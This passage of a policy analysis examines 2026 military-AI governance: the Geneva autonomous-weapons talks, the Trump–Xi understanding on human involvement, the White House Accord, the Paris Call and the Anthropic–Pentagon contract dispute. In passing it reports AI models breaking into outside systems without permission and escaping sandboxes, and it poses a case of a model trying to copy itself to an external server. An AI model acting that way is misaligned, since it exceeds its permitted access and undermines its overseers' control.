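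China has long taken a position between the two camps. It has said it supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that this support commits it to little.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The most cited count of their supporters, made halfway through the conference, is in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" one, and a government that is open to negotiating may still reject the result. But 98 is well over half the number of parties to the convention, and a majority vote might well have produced a treaty mandate.

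#### Progress or postponement?

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward" and said that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. His assessment has some merit. Since 2023 the experts had been working on a "set of elements" of an instrument, and now they have to write the instrument itself by a fixed date. Leaving its legal form open also kept the United States and Russia in the negotiations. Without them, the remaining states could have written a stricter text, but two of the countries most able to build autonomous weapons would have had no part in it.

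It can also help to agree on what a rule says before deciding whether a court could apply it. Governments might accept a clear rule against autonomous weapons that target people, for example, if they could leave that decision for later. Making the rule binding would then be a smaller step.

The ICRC said it "regrets" that the conference failed to agree a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and said it delays a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. In their view, the conference avoided a decision that will be just as hard in 2028, under the same consensus rule, and armies will have spent two more years buying autonomous weapons. A state that has invested in such a weapon is then less likely to vote to ban it.

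Uncertainty about whether a text will be binding also affects how it is drafted. A government that does not want a treaty has reason to weaken every sentence in case the text becomes binding. If it expects a voluntary text, it can accept strong sentences at little risk and then refuse to make them binding. Either way, opponents lose little by taking part, while supporters must decide how much substance to give up for a treaty they may not get.

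The conference seems to have postponed decisions about law, since no state took on a new legal duty and none gave up its veto. It did make progress on the drafting task, which changed from "elements of an instrument" to an instrument, though that is modest after more than a decade. The 2027 draft should show whether the postponement or the progress matters more. If it has a workable definition and uses "shall" in its rules on specific weapons, the delay will seem reasonable.

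The 98 states could also negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the consensus rule, as other groups of states did for landmines and cluster munitions. They would then have to choose between narrow and wide coverage. A strict treaty without the United States and Russia would mainly bind the states least likely to build such weapons, although it might make the weapons harder to defend in public. Even a protocol under the convention would bind only the states that chose to join it.

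### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days before the Geneva conference ended without a treaty mandate. American officials said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in major military actions. The two governments' accounts of the meeting differ in important ways.

The American account comes mainly from television interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC about the understanding the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Trump was less specific. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation of the technology. The White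 House's *ICYMI* (2026) publicised another interview, on Fox News, in which he discussed it.

The Chinese account is a written summary by Xinhua, the state news agency. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 杨 and 王 (2026) reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. They do not mention weapons or military decisions. They attribute this statement to Xi, and the only agreement they report between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), on the September meeting in Washington, has a similar line about human control and does not mention military use. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the Shenzhen talks as a contrast between the two leaders' approaches.

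Bessent may still have been right, since official summaries leave a lot out and Xi may have considered the military point too sensitive to publish. But if China later put an AI system in charge of a strike, Washington could cite only its own officials' statements. The 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons is firmer in this respect, because *世界周刊* (2026), a programme on the state broadcaster China Central Television, still describes it as the two presidents' joint position.

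#### "Major" and "involved"

Bessent described the understanding in three ways that differ in meaning. The table compares them with Xi's words, using the drone that hunts for missile launchers as an example.

| Wording | Does it cover one drone attacking one launcher? |
|---|---|
| Bessent: humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes | Yes |
| Bessent: AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Probably not, since one launcher is hardly major |
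| Bessent: no "major military operation" launched without a human involved | No |
| Xi: AI always under human control | Possibly, but the Chinese summary does not mention weapons |

Nobody has explained what counts as "major". It could depend on the number of people killed, the value of the target or the risk of starting a war. If an AI system sent a thousand drones across a border, each to attack one vehicle, each strike would be small but the operation as a whole would clearly be major. A cyberattack that shuts down a city's electricity might kill nobody on the first day, so a government could call it minor, even though patients could die once hospitals ran out of fuel for their generators.

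Bessent's third version requires human involvement only at launch. Once a general has ordered an offensive, software could choose every target for the next month without breaking the understanding.

"Involved" is weaker than "in control". A person might be involved by approving each strike, monitoring the attack with the power to stop it, receiving a report afterwards or having written the software's instructions a year earlier. The American directive at least requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise judgment over the use of force. The Shenzhen wording, as Bessent gave it, does not require even that. The Pentagon could probably comply without changing any of its plans, so for the United States the understanding has very little of what treaty scholars call "depth". Its depth for China is harder to judge because outsiders know less about Chinese military rules.

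The two sides use different names for the technology. Bessent spoke of "SI", for super intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed in September to use that term. 赵 (2026), in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, reported that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording. In Xinhua's summary of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" and Trump of "super intelligence". Trump, who ordered the US government to adopt the new term on 29 September, treats it as just a change of name. But a lawyer looking for a loophole could argue that an ordinary targeting program is not super intelligence and so is not covered.

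The understanding still has some value. If both presidents accept in principle that machines should not start a war alone, officials have something to build on, and the incident channel the two countries set up in September gives them a way to talk when a system fails. The leaders could also reach a vague understanding in one meeting. But Udinmwen noted that it came as Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies, which makes it harder to work out the details.

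According to China Central Television's summary of a September 2026 CNN report, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and the military came to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board it when an officer rechecked the intelligence and discovered that AI had helped to write it. A human was involved from the start, because the analyst had used the chatbot and passed on its mistake. A second person with the time and authority to check stopped the boarding, and Bessent's wording does not require such a person.

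## What do the accords of 2026 require of those who signed them?

Besides the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, governments and AI companies made three sets of promises about AI in the autumn of 2026, none of them legally binding. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six American companies promised to control and audit their most advanced models. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a group of governments and companies promised to cooperate on testing models and sharing warnings. The United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

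| Question | White House Accord | Paris Call | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promised? | Six companies; Trump also signed | Nine governments and nine companies, on the Dutch list of 10 November | The two governments |
| What did they promise? | Four layers of controls and audits | Companies: disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, some outside testing. Governments: channels for whistleblowers | A channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits |
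| By when? | No date reported | No date | Next dialogue by or in November 2026; no date for the channel |
| Who checks? | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | National authorities that have set standards; outside evaluators "where appropriate" | Nobody named |
| What follows a breach? | No legal penalty | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

### The White House Accord

Trump signed the accord on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. As Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks:

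1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
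4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, but financial auditors apply published accounting standards under the supervision of regulators. The accord leaves the standards for AI safety to the companies, which agreed to meet regularly to establish them. Until those standards exist, an auditor can say whether a company's controls work as designed, but has no agreed basis for saying that a model is too dangerous to release.

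Suppose a company decides to hold back any model that completes at least eight of the ten steps in a simulated attack on a power grid, and its new model completes seven. The monitoring records the result correctly, the internal team and the auditor confirm it, the board committee reads their reports, and the company releases the model. A more cautious company with a limit of five steps would have held the same model back, but both companies would have complied with the accord.

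Mascellino does not say who chooses or pays the auditor, so presumably the company does both. He also mentions no duty to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. The board committee may be less independent than it sounds. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

The four layers could still do some good. An engineer's warning that might once have stopped with a manager would now have a route to the board, and directors who ignored it might have trouble defending themselves in court. The clause on hacking addresses a real problem. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar failures during tests.

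#### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord is legally a voluntary pledge, so nobody can use it to sue or fine a company that never appoints an auditor. Other laws might cover some breaches. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could in principle act against a company that told customers independent auditors had checked its models when none had. It would find it much harder to act against a company that hired a friendly auditor.

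Companies that want government contracts or export licences may also care what the president thinks of them. A promise signed in front of a president could put some of the same pressure on companies that ministry guidance does in Japan, but only if the president seems likely to follow up. The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving them legal force. But Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, so a company that lets its audits lapse has little reason to fear that a law will follow.

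#### What the government undertook

Trump signed the accord, but Mascellino describes no promise by the government, and the four layers apply to companies. A federal agency that trained a frontier model for its own use would apparently have no obligations under the accord, so it would not need a national-security exemption. A model that one of the six companies sells to the Pentagon is a harder case. The company's controls should still apply, but an outside auditor might need a security clearance to see how the model behaves in use.

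The government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026 and was still confidential in September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump three weeks before the accord, urged him to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. The framework may include government promises to the companies, but the public could not read any such promises when the companies signed the accord.

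This secrecy also makes it hard to judge what the companies have done since. A company that already worked with an outside evaluator could count that contract as its third layer, so even a public announcement that it had appointed an auditor would not show that the accord had changed its conduct.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the talks that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. That day, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups, and said the text was open to more signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. Neither government explains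 the omission. The remaining nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks* (2026), although Bessent took part in the talks. Neither xAI nor NVIDIA is on the lists of signatories, so Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the accord and the Paris Call. In Washington, Google and Meta promised outside audits, but they have not joined the Paris promise on shutting models down.

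Chief executives signed the Paris Call alongside heads of government, and it has no clauses on ratification, entry into force or disputes. It is best read as a political declaration with corporate pledges attached.

#### Outside testing "where appropriate"

Developers promise to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A second qualifier follows: "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Each of these phrases gives a developer a different reason to do less:

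- "Where appropriate" lets it decide that a particular model needs no outside test.
- "Proportionate to the risk" ties the test to an estimate of risk. The developer will often have made that estimate itself, and an outside test might have shown it to be wrong.
- "Consistent with existing practices" suggests that a developer which already gives outsiders a week with each new model need not offer more.

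The verb "support" is also vague. It could mean giving evaluators full access to an unreleased model, or just answering their emails.

Some of this wording is defensible. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and few people would want them to spend three months on every minor update. The companies that signed also differ widely. Synthesia makes video-generation software, so a test for biological-weapons risks that suits an OpenAI model could be pointless for Synthesia's products. But drafters could have allowed for these differences by naming the kinds of model that need a test, or by asking developers to publish their reasons when they decide against one.

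Another sentence in the Paris Call is much firmer. All signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation. The sentence omits "where appropriate", so a campaigner could argue that it requires outside testing. A company could reply that the more specific sentence about developers should prevail. It could also point out that the standards are those "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Where the authorities have no such standards, there is nothing to comply with, and few of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed have binding rules on testing AI.

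#### The firmer promises

Developers also promise, without any qualifier, to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and "known risks". The declaration does not say to whom, so a confidential letter to a regulator might be enough. A company that does little testing also has fewer known risks to disclose.

The shutdown promise is more demanding. Developers commit to having ways to stop models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This covers models that a company has not released, such as those that broke out of their sandboxes earlier in the year. It would not help with a model whose *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are already on other people's computers. For these open-weight models, developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards.

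Governments promised less, and their clearest commitment is to offer secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, but this does not oblige them to pass any. The signatories say they are committed to information sharing and early warning on incidents, but in the detailed wording they only recognise the value of better reporting and "of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". If a French company's model broke into a Norwegian hospital's network, France could keep quiet and still argue that it had kept to the text, though Norway would have good reason to complain.

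The Paris Call has no national-security exemption, but its wording could partly serve as one. The signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, and they decide for themselves what is sensitive. If a government institute found that a model could help design a nerve agent, it should not publish the instructions. But the word "non-sensitive" would also let it withhold a result that embarrassed a national champion.

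Governments have also published slightly different versions of the text. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, while the Canadian version omits it. The word is in the introduction and creates no duty, but it would help a government that later wanted to propose inspections.

### The US–China channel

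The United States and China announced their channel in separate statements after Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes both. The American statement, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), says the two countries agreed on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and would next exchange views "by November 2026". The Chinese statement says "AI incidents" and "in November 2026". The two passages are otherwise nearly identical, which makes this a much firmer agreement than the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions.

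Neither passage defines an "incident". Three invented cases show why a definition would matter:

- During a test, an American company's model breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. This is surely an incident, though Washington might not know about it until the company decided to report it.
- Because of a software fault, a Chinese naval drone sails towards an American ship. This could go through the AI channel or through military contacts. In September the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.
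- Engineers in either country catch a model trying to copy itself to an outside server and stop it in time. The other country would learn a lot from hearing about this, but a report would reveal what the model can do and how nearly its developer lost control of it.

The quoted passages do not oblige either government to use the channel, even in the first case, or specify who would answer a message or how quickly. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials from both countries met in New York before the summit and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. The announced agreement mentions an exchange of views and a channel, but not early warnings.

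Leaving "incident" undefined lets either government use the channel for anything that worries it. If the two had agreed on a list, an official facing a new kind of failure might have decided there was no need to call because it was not on the list. The lack of a definition works well when both governments want to talk, but it gives neither grounds for complaint if the other stays silent.

#### The "minimum guardrails"

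BigGo Finance reported that Trump and Xi had agreed on the "minimum guardrails" Trump mentioned at Shenzhen, but Xinhua's Chinese summary of the meeting does not mention any. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the same gathering. He may therefore have meant measures that each country would adopt for itself, perhaps voluntary ones like the accord. Because he and Xi did not define the guardrails, nobody could say what would count as a breach.

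The Shenzhen conversation took place within the deadline for the next exchange on AI, but the September passages do not specify who must take part. A government could therefore claim that the presidents' meeting met the deadline, even if no specialists had discussed anything technical.

### Do such texts lead to law or replace it?

Defenders say a voluntary text can establish what people expect of a responsible company or government before anyone is ready to legislate. Zuckerberg, speaking about the accord at the White House, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". On this view, the US–China channel is valuable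 because officials will still be in place after the friendly mood between the presidents has passed.

Voluntary promises have come before binding rules in AI. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California's 2025 statute on frontier models then required large developers to publish such frameworks. The promise may not have caused the law, but it presumably made the law harder to oppose, because companies had already said the requirement was reasonable. Legislators could likewise copy the accord's four layers into a bill and add deadlines and a regulator. Courts might also treat regular outside audits as part of reasonable care if enough companies adopt them. The Paris Call has a possible next step too, since Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that the British government wants to take international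 AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

Critics answer that a government can use a voluntary text to deflect calls for a law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The declaration cites several earlier texts as groundwork, including the Seoul commitments and the G7's Hiroshima process. Defenders can read that list as steady progress, while critics can read it as governments repeatedly promising to build a framework without setting a date.

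Both accounts are plausible, and the same text could have both effects in different places. The accord might help a state legislature write a law while helping the White House argue that Congress doesn't need to pass one. The texts set no date for reviewing progress and name no one to report on it, which makes it harder to tell which effect is stronger.

The cost of keeping a promise may also affect whether a company wants a law. A company that pays for thorough audits and delays a release because of them has a reason to want a law that makes its competitors do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic could be in this position if they take the Paris Call seriously while Google and Meta stay outside it. A company that can satisfy "where appropriate" with its existing arrangements bears no extra cost and gains little from a law. The qualifiers that make these texts easy to sign may therefore also weaken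 the pressure to make them binding, though that depends on whether companies keep voluntary pledges at all.

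## How do the United States and China exempt their own agencies at home?

Both countries have detailed rules on AI, but those rules do not cover most military and intelligence use. American rules for federal agencies expressly exclude "national security systems". China's main rules on generative AI need no such exclusion because they cover only services offered to the public. Where the general rules do not apply, the most specific limit on how an agency uses a model may be in its contract with the supplier. One clause in those contracts led to two lawsuits in the United States in 2026.

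### Which American systems follow the ordinary rules

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the AI rules for federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10. Both memoranda are instructions from a president's staff to agencies, so a later administration can withdraw them. M-25-21 also gives the public no rights, so a person harmed by an agency's software cannot sue over a breach of the memorandum alone.

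The strictest duties apply to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A benefits agency that uses software to decide which disability claims to refuse, for example, must test the software first, assess its effects on the public, monitor it and train the staff who use it. Where appropriate, claimants must be able to get a human review. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements.

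The ordinary rules do not apply to AI "being used as a component of a National Security System". Federal law defines such a system, roughly, as one that holds classified information or is used for intelligence, military command, weapons or the direct fulfilment of military and intelligence missions. Routine administration, such as payroll and logistics, generally falls outside the definition. The rules should therefore cover software that corrects soldiers' pay, but not software that helps the army choose targets.

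Intelligence agencies have a further exemption. M-25-21 only encourages them to follow the practices for high-impact AI, even when the AI runs on an ordinary office network. If the CIA used AI on such a network to reject job applicants, it would not have to test the software or offer applicants a human review. Skipping the test would be hard to justify even if the agency argued that its hiring criteria are sensitive.

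The public record of government AI use has the same gaps as the rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to list a use of AI in their annual inventories when they are unsure whether to include it, but exempts national security systems and the intelligence agencies. As a result, nobody can use the inventories to work out how much government AI the ordinary rules don't cover.

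### Waivers and missed deadlines

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices required for high-impact AI for a particular system. The Federation of American Scientists notes that M-24-10, a Biden administration memo, also had a waiver process.

Suppose a hurricane has destroyed thousands of homes, and the relief agency wants software to sort the claims at once, but testing it would take six weeks. The officer may waive the test after deciding in writing, based on a risk assessment for that system, that testing would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate the decision and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must send OMB the justification and evidence within 30 days. It must also publish a summary, as far as law and government policy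 allow.

This procedure is fairly demanding. Its main weakness is that the agency decides whether to grant its own waiver. OMB learns of the waiver afterwards, and M-25-21 does not require OMB's consent.

Agencies can also avoid the practices without a waiver. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the AI officer certifies it, though the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. An agency may also conclude that its software is not high-impact because it is not a "principal basis" for decisions. In the disability example, the agency could say that staff make the decisions and the software only advises them. That may be true, but it is also possible that staff approve whatever the software recommends.

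The available figures suggest that compliance has been uneven. Agencies had to publish compliance plans by 30 September 2025, and FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, found roughly 20 plans and 14 AI strategies across 22 agencies. After the April 2026 deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance. It reported that some, including NASA, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some of their AI uses or were still finishing, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely. The reclassifications are the hardest to assess, since an agency may have been correcting an honest mistake or avoiding the work.

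A total for waivers is harder to establish. M-25-21 has each agency publish its own summaries and does not require a government-wide count.

The Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement and border control, now has a much broader waiver. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, its chief AI officer may waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on particular uses. OMB's memorandum should still apply to the department's high-impact systems, but the bans are the department's own, and one official inside it can now lift them. The waiver is not limited to emergencies, which weakens the argument that bans without an emergency waiver are likely to be drafted more narrowly.

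The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has gone in the same direction. Its January 2026 strategy memorandum ordered the creation of a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas in which to remove obstacles. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed it, argued that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what their users intend.

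### What replaced the 2024 list of prohibited uses

M-25-21 excludes national security systems on the grounds that other policies govern them. When Vought signed it, those policies included National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had issued in October 2024. A companion framework barred national-security agencies from certain uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing humans from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

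Some of the prohibitions added little because they banned only conduct that was already unlawful, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech. Others banned specific uses regardless of whether they were otherwise legal, so an analyst could check a proposed system against them without first resolving a constitutional question.

In June 2026, Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* confirms that the rescinded memorandum was Biden's. The "associated guidance" almost certainly includes the framework and its list.

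The new memorandum bars national-security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and it keeps commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. But the ban does not cover authorised, lawful surveillance, so its reach depends on what the law permits and who may authorise surveillance.

Trump's memorandum gave OMB and a committee on national security systems 90 days, until early September, to write a more detailed governance policy that matches M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". That policy could restore many of the lost safeguards, but the memorandum doesn't require them to publish it. A classified annex was due at the same time. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

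### "Any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

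In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January memorandum then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon has a serious argument. Congress, the courts and an elected president decide what the armed forces may do, and Anthropic is unelected. If five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to know which model each program used before giving an order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, stresses the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical software "reserves control over lawful military uses". Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would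 never hold a veto over his department.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without people, and that AI makes possible surveillance of Americans that "existing law was not written to address". A law may tolerate the collection of scattered records because nobody has the staff to read them all. An AI model can read them all, so the same law permits much more surveillance than legislators had in mind. Even if Anthropic is right, one can still think that fixing the problem is Congress's job.

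#### How the limit moves

Suppose the Pentagon buys phone-location records from a commercial data broker and asks a model to identify the Americans who attended a series of protests. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told senators in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. If the agency is right and no other law forbids the search, the search is a "lawful use". The table compares the "lawful use" clause with a ban on mass surveillance, assuming that the search counts as mass surveillance.

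| What happens to the law | "Any lawful use" | "No mass surveillance of Americans" |
|---|---|---|
| Government lawyers conclude that bought data needs no warrant | Search allowed | Search prohibited |
| Congress bans such purchases | Search prohibited | Search prohibited |
| Congress later repeals the ban | Search allowed again | Search prohibited |

The contract's wording is the same in every row. The middle row counts in the Pentagon's favour, because a contract tied to the law becomes stricter whenever Congress tightens the law.

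A new interpretation of a law is harder to notice than a new law. From 2006, the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. A secret court had accepted that almost all phone records could be relevant. The public learned of this in 2013, and a federal appeals court rejected the interpretation in 2015. Until the 2013 disclosure, a supplier that had agreed to "any lawful use" could not have known that the government treated bulk collection as lawful.

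Anthropic's wording is also vague. "Mass" could mean a thousand people or a million, and someone has to decide whether analysing records that another agency collected counts as surveillance. If the supplier decides, then a private company is interpreting the limits of the Pentagon's operations, as the Pentagon says.

#### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. It published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and said the deal had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and several of the limits refer to other rules.

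The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive requires human judgment rather than manual control, so this limit may rarely apply unless another rule is stricter.

The first version of the contract banned "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". A government lawyer could say that monitoring under any internal guideline is constrained, or that records for sale to anyone are no longer private. A much better amendment, published on 2 March, prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially, so it seems to forbid the protest search. But it begins with "Consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI can read this as a reminder that the law also applies, while the Pentagon could argue that the ban goes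 no further than the law. The amendment also covers only deliberate surveillance, so it might not protect Americans whose messages turn up in a search aimed at foreigners.

OpenAI says a change in the law would not loosen the contract, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published extracts only partly support this. They date the weapons directive to 25 January 2023, which should fix at least its testing requirements. But they cite "applicable law" and "Department policy" without a date, and lawyers would often take such phrases to mean whatever law and policy are in force at the time. The extracts cite the two surveillance statutes by the years Congress first passed them, and Congress has since amended both. Even if the contract fixed the text of a law, the law's interpretation could still change. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the point,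 but The Intercept (2026) complained that the public had to take OpenAI's assurances without proof.

OpenAI relies more on technical control. It runs the model on cloud servers, keeps its own safety software running and involves staff with security clearances, so it may notice a misuse that Anthropic could not have seen. This is an advantage over a written promise. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that many observers suspect the safeguards are weak, because the Pentagon had just refused similar ones to Anthropic.

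Trump's June memorandum may undermine OpenAI's arrangement. It directs national-security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Safety software prevents a use whenever it blocks a request. The government could approve OpenAI's safeguards in advance, but they would last only as long as the approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. They report these waivers to two White House advisers but need not publish them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reads the memorandum as an attempt to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic.

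#### Two courts, two answers

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that would have let him treat Anthropic as essential and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Three days later, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems.

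Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair procedure. The government had set out its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

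A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks. That fear can be reconciled with the California findings, because Anthropic cannot alter a copy of Claude that the Pentagon already runs but could train the next version differently. The courts differ more over how much evidence the government needs that Anthropic intends to do so.

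For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Neither ruling prevents the Pentagon from insisting on "any lawful use" in its next contract.

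### China regulates what the public can use

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Article 2 applies them to the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, research institutes, schools and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

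The article does not mention the army, the police or the ministries. It exempts systems that the public cannot use, whoever runs them. A military unit that uses a language model to plan exercises is therefore outside the measures, as is a police force that uses one to summarise interviews. But if a city government opened a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing, the measures would seem to apply to it as they would to a company's chatbot.

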